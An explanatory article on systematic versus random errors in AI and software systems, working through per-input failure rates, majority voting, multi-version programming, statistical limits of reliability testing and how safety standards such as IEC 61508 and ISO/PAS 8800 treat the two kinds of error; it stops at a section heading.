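# Systematic and random errors in AI, and why the difference matters for safety

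## What systematic and random errors are

An AI system makes a systematic error when it fails repeatedly on a particular kind of input. An error is random if it was equally likely on any input and is no more likely to recur on the input where it happened. Two systems can have the same overall error rate but make different kinds of error. Suppose two programs each misread 1% of chest X-rays. The first is equally likely to misread any X-ray, and if a doctor ran a misread image through it again, the answer would almost certainly be right. The second always misses one rare lung disease, which 1% of the patients have, and is right about everyone else. A hospital that tested both programs on its usual patients would record about the same score for each.

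The two programs differ in their per-input failure rate, p(x), which is the chance that a system fails if it gets the same input x again. For the first program, p(x) is 0.01 on every X-ray, while for the second it is 1 on X-rays of the rare disease and 0 on the rest. The average error rate is the mean of p(x) over the inputs a system receives, and it is 0.01 for both programs. The X-rays of the rare disease form a slice, a set of inputs that share a feature. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, where they describe "error slices" and give the example of a model that does poorly at spotting toxic comments about one demographic group.

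The average also depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs when the system is in use. Software engineers were using the term by the 1980s. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treated each input to a running program as a random draw, with some inputs more likely than others. Suppose a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the rare disease starts using the second X-ray program. The program's average error rate rises from 1% to 20% without any change to the program itself, while the first program's rate would be 1% at any clinic.

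The same thing can happen between two users of one product. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that one person may keep meeting the inputs that trigger a fault while another seldom does. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. At those rates, a user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87% right answers, and a user who did the reverse would get about 59%.

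### Two separate questions

People can call an error systematic or random based on whether it recurs when the same input is given again, or based on whether failures are concentrated in kinds of input that a person could describe. One doesn't determine the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | Failures gather in a describable kind of input | Failures gather in no describable kind of input |
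|---|---|---|
| **The same input fails again** | A small language model gets multiplications with many digits and carries wrong | A classifier mislabels one photograph and correctly labels a near-copy that looks identical |
| **The same input may succeed next time** | Train drivers occasionally pass a red signal, mostly at a few badly placed signals | A passing hardware fault flips one bit and spoils one calculation |

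Different fields classify errors by different criteria. JCGM, the international committee that standardises the language of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone measures the same thing again. Zhang and colleagues define error slices by the kind of input. Engineers sometimes sort errors by cause. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) defines systematic errors as those with a shared cause, such as a term missing from a dictionary, so that one repair removes many of them. It counts novel misspellings as random because they have no common cause, even if the program would fail on the same misspelling every time. It puts hallucinations, where a language model produces something the source text does not contain, in a third category.

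The multiplication example comes from *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), which tested five small models on 16,991 problems. Each model was set to always choose its most likely next token (a word, part of a word or a digit), which is meant to produce the same answer each time. Qwen3.5-2B solved 66.6% of the problems in which neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit numbers. Problems with more carries generally led to more errors. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits also followed a pattern. In the tens column, 92.7% of them were odd when the correct digit was odd and even when it was even, compared with about 44% expected from guessing. The Llama and Gemma models in the test did not show this odd-even pattern.

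Failures that recur but don't belong to an obvious category are harder to anticipate. Zhao describes pairs of images that differ slightly in their pixels and look the same to a person but receive different labels. Conventional software has the same problem. Musa and Ackerman noted that an input that works and one that fails may differ by a single bit out of thousands. A tester who finds a failing input like this can reproduce the failure at will but may still not know which other inputs will fail.

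These cases also show that "the same input" needs a definition. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If x is the exact text, each format has its own p(x). If x is the question, however it is formatted, p(x) is an average over the formats and can fall between 0 and 1 even for a deterministic program.

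The hardware fault in the bottom row of the table is the closest to pure chance. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty graphics chips in language model training, describes chips that return wrong results without a crash or a warning, typically because a bit has flipped. A transient fault of this kind does not depend on the content of the input. Some chips, however, have permanent faults, which recur.

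In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason describes British studies of train drivers who passed red signals. A relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases over a given period. Reason attributes this to those signals being hard to see or badly sited. A driver who misses one of them today may well stop at it tomorrow, but the failures still cluster at the same few signals.

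Language models can behave in the same way, because the services that run them do not always return the same output for the same input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines report asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers differed because servers handle requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, and a different order gives a slightly different total. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched. Different wording is not failure,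 and both birthplaces are correct, but the experiment shows that p(x) need not be 0 or 1 even at temperature 0.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation was negligible for tokens to which a model gave a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the inputs that produce these intermediate probabilities share a feature, errors that appear in some runs but not others will still be concentrated among inputs with that feature.

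A formula for addition errors from *The Shape of Addition* (2026) makes the idea quantitative. When a language model adds long numbers, each column needs a carry from the columns to its right. The researchers assume that the network represents this carry as a continuous value, that noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the value, and that the network then rounds it down. Let δ be the fractional part of the true value, and let Q(z) be the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The carry comes out too low with probability Q(δ/σ) and too high with probability Q((1 − δ)/σ), and the error rate is the sum of the two. When σ = 0.1, a column with δ = 0.5 goes wrong less than once in a million tries, while a column with δ = 0.05 goes wrong about 31% of the time. If fresh noise enters on every run, a failed sum has a good chance of being right on the next attempt, but almost all the failures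 occur in sums with a carry value close to a whole number. The formula is a theory of addition errors, and when Bolton and colleagues fitted it to multiplication, it did worse than a flat line.

### Why a learned system might fail by kind of input

*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook on machine learning in production, gives several good reasons to expect errors to cluster in systems that learn from examples. One is that the training data may include too few examples of some cases. A driverless train may detect adult pedestrians accurately but miss children or unicyclists if none appeared in the training images, because nothing in training corrected the model on those cases.

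Misleading cues are another source of systematic error. Certain animals usually appear in photographs against certain backgrounds, so a model can do well in training by relying on the background. It then makes mistakes on exactly those pictures where the background is unusual for the animal. For example, it labels a dog in snow as a wolf and fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

Every installed copy of a model uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so all copies fail on the same inputs. Kästner contrasts this with steel axles, which break largely independently of one another. Safety engineers draw the same contrast more generally between random hardware failures and design faults. Separate models trained on the same data also tend to make similar mistakes, because they pick up the same false cues. The size of these clusters of errors in any particular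 system has to be measured.

### How people err

Research on human error makes a similar distinction, which predates machine learning. Researchers who study movement separate constant error, the average distance and direction by which someone misses, from variable error, the scatter around that average. Schmidt, Lee and colleagues' *Using constant error and variable error* illustrates the difference with two riflemen that Alphonse Chapanis described in 1951. Rifleman A's shots scatter widely around the centre of the target, while Rifleman B's land close together but off to one side. Chapanis thought B was much the better shot, because simply adjusting the sights would give him a perfect score, but no adjustment would fix A's scatter.

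That conclusion holds only because B misses by the same amount every time. The X-ray program that overlooks one disease is more like a marksman who shoots accurately at every distance except one. Someone would first have to notice which distance was the problem, and adjusting his sights to correct it would make him miss at every other distance.

Reason's classification of errors is based on intention. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly, such as when a physician writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A lapse is a failure of memory, and his example is a nurse who gives a dose late. In a mistake, the person acts as planned but the plan is wrong. A physician may use the wrong formula to adjust a drug for a patient with kidney disease, or a junior doctor may not know that such patients need an adjustment at all. The junior doctor's error is systematic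 because it will recur with each kidney patient until somebody explains that the drug needs adjusting.

Reason denies that slips and lapses happen by chance, though they look more random. Fatigue, heat, noise and interruptions make them more likely, and habit shapes the form they take. One nurse in *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* gave a patient co-codamol instead of codeine. She was busy, and the patient had only just switched from co-codamol, which he had always taken. Similar circumstances lead different people to make similar errors. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, wrote that "far from being random, mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns". His definition of error makes this claim slightly easier to defend, because the 1990 version that appears in the medical course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* excludes failures due to "some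 chance agency".

Comparing people with machines is complicated because many of Reason's patterns concern the circumstances of the work and have little to do with the content of the case. A radiologist who misses more at the end of a night shift makes errors that cluster by hour. If fatigue makes the radiologist miss every disease equally often, those errors will look almost random when sorted by disease. So whether they count as systematic depends partly on whether x means the X-ray alone or the X-ray together with the hour and the state of the reader.

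### Two opposite claims about AI

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that human errors cluster and AI errors do not. This contradicts a common view that AI errors cluster while human errors are random. Reason's work is also evidence against the claim about people. Schneier and Sanders argue that human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge, so someone who makes one calculus mistake is likely to make others. People also make more errors when they are tired or distracted, and their errors often come with an admission of ignorance. Institutions have adapted to these patterns, for example by rotating dealers in casinos and counting surgical instruments in hospitals.

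They say the errors of large language models arrive "without any clustering around particular topics". A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally confident either way. They conclude that society needs new kinds of checks. One is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different ways and combine the answers, which a person being questioned would not put up with. That would help with errors that vary between attempts but do little about an error that returns each time. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), which measured how stable models' analyses of customer feedback were, warns that "repeatability can preserve a systematic error".

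Kästner takes the opposite position, that mistakes are usually not random. He imagines an obstacle detector for trains that has an average accuracy of 99.99% but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. The percentage makes it seem natural to treat every prediction as having the same small chance of being wrong, but he considers that dangerous.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Schneier and Sanders are writing about chatbots, and about topics as people divide them up, such as calculus or farm animals. Kästner is writing about predictive models in general, and says their mistakes may follow features of the input "in non-obvious ways". A model's errors could be spread across every school subject and still be concentrated in questions with long numbers. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention that language models favour familiar place names when asked about more exotic locations,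 and that some lose track of facts in the middle of long documents. Both weaknesses are tied to a kind of input, which fits poorly with the claim that errors are spread evenly.

Studies that sort errors into types do not resolve the dispute. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared faulty passages from mathematical solutions by meaning and found that language models' errors formed tighter groups than people's. Ten dimensions accounted for 62.46% of the variation among the models' errors and 56.15% among the human ones. The gap is modest, but it runs against Schneier and Sanders. The evidence in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) leans toward their view. That paper examined the 81 lowest-scoring of 1,500 test cases from a system that handles repair claims. Many were not real failures, and no single type of error dominated the rest. Both studies grouped errors by what went wrong, but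 a model could make one type of mistake on many kinds of questions, or many types on one kind. Resolving the dispute therefore requires knowing which inputs lead to errors and whether they do so repeatedly.

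## Theory: why the same error rate can mean different dangers

A hospital could run either of the two X-ray programs for months and see no difference between them, unless someone sorted the failures by disease. If each patient has one X-ray and patients arrive in no particular order, both programs fail on a new patient with probability 0.01, and nobody can tell when the next failure will come. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes the same point about conventional software. A design fault makes a program fail whenever certain inputs arrive, but the failures look random to users, who can't predict their inputs. The two X-ray programs behave differently only when an input is repeated, the mix of patients changes, or one person keeps supplying similar inputs, and p(x) determines how large the difference is.

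### Failing twice on the same input

Let m be the average error rate, the mean of p(x) over the operational profile. Suppose someone runs a system twice on the same input, and the result of one run has no influence on the other. On input x, both runs fail with probability p(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both runs fail) = E[p(x)²] = m² + Var(p)

where E means the average over the operational profile and Var(p) is the variance of p(x), the average squared distance between p(x) and m. If every input were equally likely to fail, the variance would be zero and only m² would remain. The variance is therefore the extra chance of a double failure that comes from some inputs being harder than others.

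A variance is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Since p(x) lies between 0 and 1, p(x)² is never larger than p(x), so E[p(x)²] is at most m and the variance is at most m − m², or m(1 − m). Dividing by that maximum gives

ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

which always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for purely random error, where p(x) is the same everywhere, and 1 for purely systematic error, where each input either always fails or never does. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the same quantity to repeated answers from a language model. They took it from survey statistics, where it is called the intraclass correlation and describes how alike the answers from one household are.

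A high ρ means that failures recur on the same inputs, but those inputs may have no pattern that anyone could describe. For example, a classifier that always mislabels the same thousand unrelated photographs, and no others, has a ρ of 1.

### The 1% example worked through

The random-error X-ray program is equally likely to misread any image, while the systematic-error program always misses the rare disease.

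Suppose a doctor knows that a reading was wrong and runs the image again. The chance that the retry also fails is E[p(x)²] divided by m, which equals m + ρ(1 − m). When ρ is above 0, this chance is higher than m because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard. For the random-error program, both runs fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and dividing by 0.01 gives a 1% chance that the retry fails. For the systematic-error program, p(x)² equals p(x) for every input, so both runs fail with probability 0.01, and the retry fails 100% of the time.

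Usually nobody knows that a reading is wrong, so the doctor might instead run every image three times and take the majority reading. The majority is wrong if at least two runs fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³ on an image with failure rate p. At p = 0.01 this is 0.000298, so voting cuts the random-error program's error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The systematic-error program's three runs always agree, so its error rate stays at 1%.

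A change in the mix of patients has the opposite effect. The new error rate is the average of the slices' failure rates, weighted by each slice's new share of the inputs. At the specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the rare disease, the error rate is 20% for the systematic-error program and still 1% for the random-error program. Retrying failed inputs also shifts the distribution, because hard inputs are overrepresented in the second run.

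The programs also distribute their failures differently among people. Suppose a company builds each program into a home lung scanner, 10,000 people use the scanner 100 times each, and 100 of them have the rare disease throughout. Either program produces about 10,000 wrong readings in a million uses. With the random-error program, each person has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of getting no wrong readings, so about 63% of users get at least one. Only about five of the 10,000 people would get six or more. With the systematic-error program, the 100 people who have the disease get only wrong readings, and the other 9,900 get none.

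Which program is worse depends on how much harm a single wrong reading does. If one could kill, the random-error program puts more people in danger. If a wrong reading does little damage as long as the next scan corrects it, the systematic-error program is much worse, because its 100 victims never get a correct reading. The contrast also depends on each person's inputs being similar to one another. If every use were an independent draw from the whole operational profile, 63% of users would experience at least one failure with either program.

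### A program in between

Another program fails with probability 0.505 on the 1.98% of X-rays that show a somewhat more common disease, and never fails on the others. Its average error rate is again 1%, and its ρ is 0.5.

A retry fails 50.5% of the time. Majority voting over three runs slightly raises the overall error rate, from 1% to 1.005%, because at least two of the three runs fail on an image of the disease with probability 0.5075, compared with 0.505 for one run. About 198 of the 10,000 scanner users have the disease, and they get a wrong reading about half the time. If the disease spreads to 20% of patients, the single-run error rate rises to 10.1%.

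Voting fails here because p(x) is above 0.5 on the hard inputs. A majority vote lowers the failure rate where p(x) is below 0.5 and raises it where p(x) is above 0.5, and both effects grow with more runs. Bay and Yearick extend this to questions with many possible answers, where the most common answer wins even without a majority. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each will almost certainly be right after enough votes. If it instead gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, enough votes will almost certainly select that answer, even though a single run is still right 40% of the time.

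Another program can have almost the same m and ρ but behave differently. Suppose it always misses a disease that 0.5% of patients have, and misreads any other X-ray with probability 0.005. Its average error rate is still about 1% and its ρ about 0.5, and a retry fails 50.4% of the time, almost the same as before. But a vote of three now cuts the error rate to 0.51%, because voting removes nearly all of the random part. The two programs differ more if a doctor can recognise a correct reading, so that harm occurs only after ten failures in a row. That happens on 0.5% of images with this program and about 0.002% with the one that misses its disease half the time.

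This is because ρ depends only on the mean and variance of p(x), while the outcome of three or ten runs depends on the whole distribution. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, similarly questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together. Bay and Yearick assume that p(x) follows a beta distribution, a standard smooth curve, which determines the rest of the distribution. With that assumption, the chance of ten failures in a row at m = 1% and ρ = 0.5 is about 0.1%, between the figures for the two programs.

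ρ does determine how much repeated runs help in measuring m. Bay and Yearick show that n runs on each input give as precise an estimate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) runs on separate inputs. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand runs per input are equivalent to just under two runs on separate inputs, so a tester learns far more from new inputs than from repeats. Real values can be this high. Bay and Yearick calculated 0.4 to 0.6 for mathematics problems, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a median of 0.74 for coding problems.

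These calculations assume that the runs are independent once the input is fixed. A user who asks a chatbot to try again in the same conversation breaks this assumption, since the failed answer is now part of the input and could mislead the model or help it. The calculations also treat the operational profile as given. An attacker who can choose the inputs can pick those where p(x) is highest, so the average error rate doesn't apply to them.

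### Programs that different people write

Eckhardt and Lee studied software for uses such as flight control, where a failure could kill people. Engineers had long protected hardware by installing spare parts, but copies of a program all fail on the same inputs. The proposed remedy was to have several teams write the program separately, run all the versions at once, and use the majority's output.

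To analyse this, Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the software. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of those programmers whose program would fail on x. In their model, a finished program gives the same result every time, so the randomness comes from the choice of programmer rather than from rerunning the program, but the algebra is the same as for repeated runs. If two programmers are chosen independently at random, the probability that both programs fail on a random input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ(x).

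So the programs fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for every input, apart from inputs that never occur. If some inputs are harder than others for every team, the programs' failures coincide more often than they would if they were independent, even if the teams never talk to each other or copy each other's work. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins whose bias depends on the conditions. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two sets are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, where independence would give 0.25.

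The excess is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In an example with five possible inputs by Littlewood and colleagues, the average program fails 0.58% of the time. Squaring that gives a joint failure rate of about 0.0034% for two programs, but the correct figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher.

Eckhardt and Lee used hypothetical numbers to show how this could affect a safety target, since they had no measurements of θ(x). They supposed that 98.98% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and that even the hardest input causes only 10% of programs to fail. The average program then fails twice in 10,000 uses. An engineer who assumed independent failures would calculate that a majority vote needs five versions to fail less than once in a billion uses, but it would need seventeen.

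They also proved that if no input is one that more than half the programmers get wrong, a majority vote among several versions is better on average than a single version. On an input that 60% of them get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises if more are added.

The same reasoning applies to AI-written programs if we count a language model as a programmer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 such programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed. We would expect about 115 such inputs if the programs failed independently.

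### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every team from one population, which rules out a manager deliberately choosing teams that work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed this restriction. They gave each development method its own difficulty function, so that θ_A(x) is the chance that a program written by method A fails on x, and θ_B(x) is the chance for method B. If m_A and m_B are the two average failure rates, then

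P(both fail) = m_A × m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A variance can never be negative but a covariance can, so two programs can in theory do better than independence. If one X-ray program misses only the rare lung disease and another misses only a different disease, they never fail on the same image unless a patient has both.

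Even when the covariance is positive, mixing methods usually helps a pair in which one correct program is enough. The product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares, so the programs in an AB pair fail together no more often than the average for AA and BB pairs. If AA and BB pairs fail together equally often, an AB pair is at least as good as either. But if B is much worse than A, its extra failures can outweigh the benefit of mixing, and two A programs would be better.

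Voting among three programs is less straightforward. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix that relied only on conditions people could check in practice, and Littlewood and colleagues note that programs built by three different methods can do worse than three copies of one program. For example, a hard 3% of inputs might fall into three equal parts, with program A failing on parts 1 and 2, B on parts 2 and 3, and C on parts 1 and 3. Each program fails on 2% of all inputs, and so would a vote among three copies of A. A vote among A, B and C fails on all 3%, because two of the three are wrong on each part.

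Managers also have to weigh the drawbacks of diversity. Airbus used different software versions in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. There is some evidence that diversity can help with AI-written code. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) found that pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one usually reduced joint failures, in a few cases to below the level expected if the two programs failed independently.

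Neither model can give the failure rate of a particular pair of programs. The formulas describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written, and estimating θ(x) for one input would require testing many independently written programs on it. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 people each wrote a version of the same program. Voting among three versions was about ten times as reliable as a single version on average, yet some single versions were more reliable than some groups of three. Littlewood and colleagues therefore advise measuring how often the chosen programs fail together, since no argument about how the teams worked can replace that measurement.

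### The case for preferring systematic errors

The systematic-error program has mostly looked worse so far, but people can repair it, which is a large advantage. Engineers can reproduce a recurring failure, study it, and test for it again after a change. Littlewood and colleagues define a fault as the set of failing inputs that a successful repair would make the program handle correctly. Removing the fault lowers the average error rate by the combined frequency of those inputs. For the X-ray program, that would reduce the rate from 1% to zero, and one update would fix the problem at every hospital because they all run the same program.

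A hospital that knew about the problem could also have a radiologist read the images in the slice until the program was repaired. It would need a way to recognise those images without relying on the program. Nobody knows beforehand which patients have the rare disease, so the hospital would have to go by something it could check, such as a symptom or a history of working with asbestos, and would send the radiologist many X-rays of people without the disease.

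None of this is possible with purely random error, because there is no particular set of inputs to avoid or study, and every use carries the same 1% risk. Taking a majority vote of five runs would lower that risk to about one in 100,000, but the user would have to pay for the extra runs every time. Repetition also doesn't help when there is time for only one answer or when a wrong action can't be undone, so in those situations the risk stays at 1%. A systematic error is therefore more dangerous than a random one until someone discovers it, and often less dangerous afterwards.

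Repair also follows a law of diminishing returns, according to Littlewood and colleagues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth finding. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults discovered would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm it could do. To be cautious, they recommend treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only its record since the last change.

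These arguments come from conventional software, where an engineer can often trace a failure to a few lines of code. Repairing a learned model is less predictable, because retraining it on the cases it got wrong changes weights that it also uses for other inputs. The ability to repair every copy at once is therefore also a risk, since a bad update would reach them all.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off that arises when several programs back each other up. Debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. If two teams fix whatever the same tests reveal, both programs will keep the faults that those tests can't detect.

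## Theory: estimating the risk of failures not yet seen

The calculations so far treated the average error rate, m, as known. In practice a hospital has to estimate it from tests, and a good system may pass them all even if its error rate is above zero. If a program fails each test with probability m and the tests are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when m reaches about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 1% after 300 X-rays read without an error, and 0.1% after 3,000.

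Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning behind the rule, that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. The 95% describes the test, not the program. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

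The rule holds only if the tests are independent draws from the operational profile. Under that condition, each of the two X-ray programs has about a 4.9% chance of making no errors on 300 randomly chosen patients. Clustered errors are a problem when the tests resemble one another, or when someone assumes that a bound on the average error rate applies to every kind of input.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, and that bound covers only prompts of that sort. The result is very weak evidence about rarer harms. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 is 77% as likely to pass all 520 prompts as one with a rate of 1 in 2,000, so a pass barely helps a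 tester decide between the two rates. Kaur suggests using tests that better separate safe models from unsafe ones, rather than running more tests. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A tester would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to get equally strong evidence that the rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

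### Tests that resemble one another

Suppose a company tests a driverless car in a simulator 3,000 times without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But the engineers built the tests from only 30 scenarios, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a van, and ran 100 variations of each. If the car handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others well too.

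The formula for repeated runs on one input also works here, with scenarios in place of inputs. If the correlation between tests within a scenario is ρ, then 3,000 tests in groups of 100 are equivalent to 3,000/(1 + 99ρ) independent tests. At ρ = 0.5 that is about 59, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

For example, suppose 9.5% of all possible scenarios are hard for the car. It fails slightly more than half the time in those and never in the others, so its average failure rate is 5%. The chance that none of the 30 tested scenarios is hard is 0.905³⁰, or 5%, and in that case the car passes all 3,000 tests.

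This is the worst case for a correlation of 0.5. Another car might have the same correlation because half its errors come from scenarios where it always fails and the other half are spread evenly over all other scenarios. Three thousand tests would very probably have exposed some of the evenly spread errors, so the bound for that car is only about 0.2%. The company can't tell from a clean record which of these cars it has, and it can't estimate ρ either, because there are no failures to compare. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) therefore treat two quantities as unknown: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that a run fails when the one before it did.

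### Slices that random tests miss

Fully independent tests can still miss a systematic error. Suppose an X-ray program always fails on one type of image that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, and never fails otherwise. A random sample of 10,000 X-rays has about a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of these images. In a million uses, however, the program will fail about 100 times.

The rule of three gives a correct bound here. After 10,000 clean tests, it bounds the overall failure rate at 0.03%, and the true rate is 0.01%. But it would be a mistake to conclude that each patient's risk is at most 0.03%, because the risk for patients in the slice is 100%.

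There is also a 37% chance that the sample contains exactly one image from the slice. The tester then sees a single failure in 10,000, which looks like a random error unless someone runs the same image again. To have a 95% chance of including the slice, the hospital would need about 30,000 random tests. If it already suspected that the system failed on this disease, a few X-rays from patients who have it would be enough to check, which is why researchers have developed methods for finding such slices directly.

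### Rates too low to test

Some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could confirm their reliability. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. A single copy would take more than a million years to run for that long, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years to reach the same total.

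Engineers had hoped to shorten this by repairing each bug as it appeared, recording how the failure rate fell, and extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that it would take about 340,000 years to appear.

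Fast testing helps if the system receives few inputs in use. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that handles one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot test it much faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without one. More generally, the chance that it runs another s hours without a failure is t/(t + s). The program must therefore have run for 990 hours without a failure to have a 99% chance of lasting ten more. To reduce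 the chance of a failure in those ten hours to one in a billion, it must have run for about 10 billion hours, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure.

Driverless cars have an easier target, but it is still hard to meet. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

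Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer, because some deaths will occur during testing and the statistics must distinguish two similar rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human one would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years for the same fleet. Waymo, the largest operator, had driven a little over 20 million miles when the paper was written. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. Minor crashes are more common, so evidence on them builds up sooner.

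All these mileages are calculated by assuming that every mile carries the same risk, independently of every other mile. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation but note that it may not hold. If a car reliably mishandles one unusual kind of junction, a hundred million miles on roads without such junctions will not reveal the problem.

### How safety standards treat the two kinds of error

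Since testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates, safety standards rely heavily on how engineers build a system. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. Random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times as parts degrade. Engineers can estimate their rates from the records of many similar parts, add those rates up and compare the total with a numerical target. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the design, and only a change to the design or to the way people make or use the system will remove it.

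No table gives the rate of undiscovered design mistakes. To address these, the standard sets out development methods, including reviews, programming rules and kinds of testing, which become more demanding at each of four safety integrity levels. The highest level allows a continuously operating system fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, confirming that would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, of running without a dangerous failure. The standard recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at this highest level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

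A learned component fits this scheme badly. A detector can miss wheelchair users even when its code has no bugs and its hardware works. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, therefore lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" as sources of risk from AI in road vehicles. In a worked example, BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) covers only errors caused by shortcomings in the learned component, and assumes that engineers handle hardware failures and faults in the underlying computer elsewhere.

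Manufacturers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 use the AI system's safety-related properties to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The document covers machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is provisional, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

### Combining tests with earlier confidence

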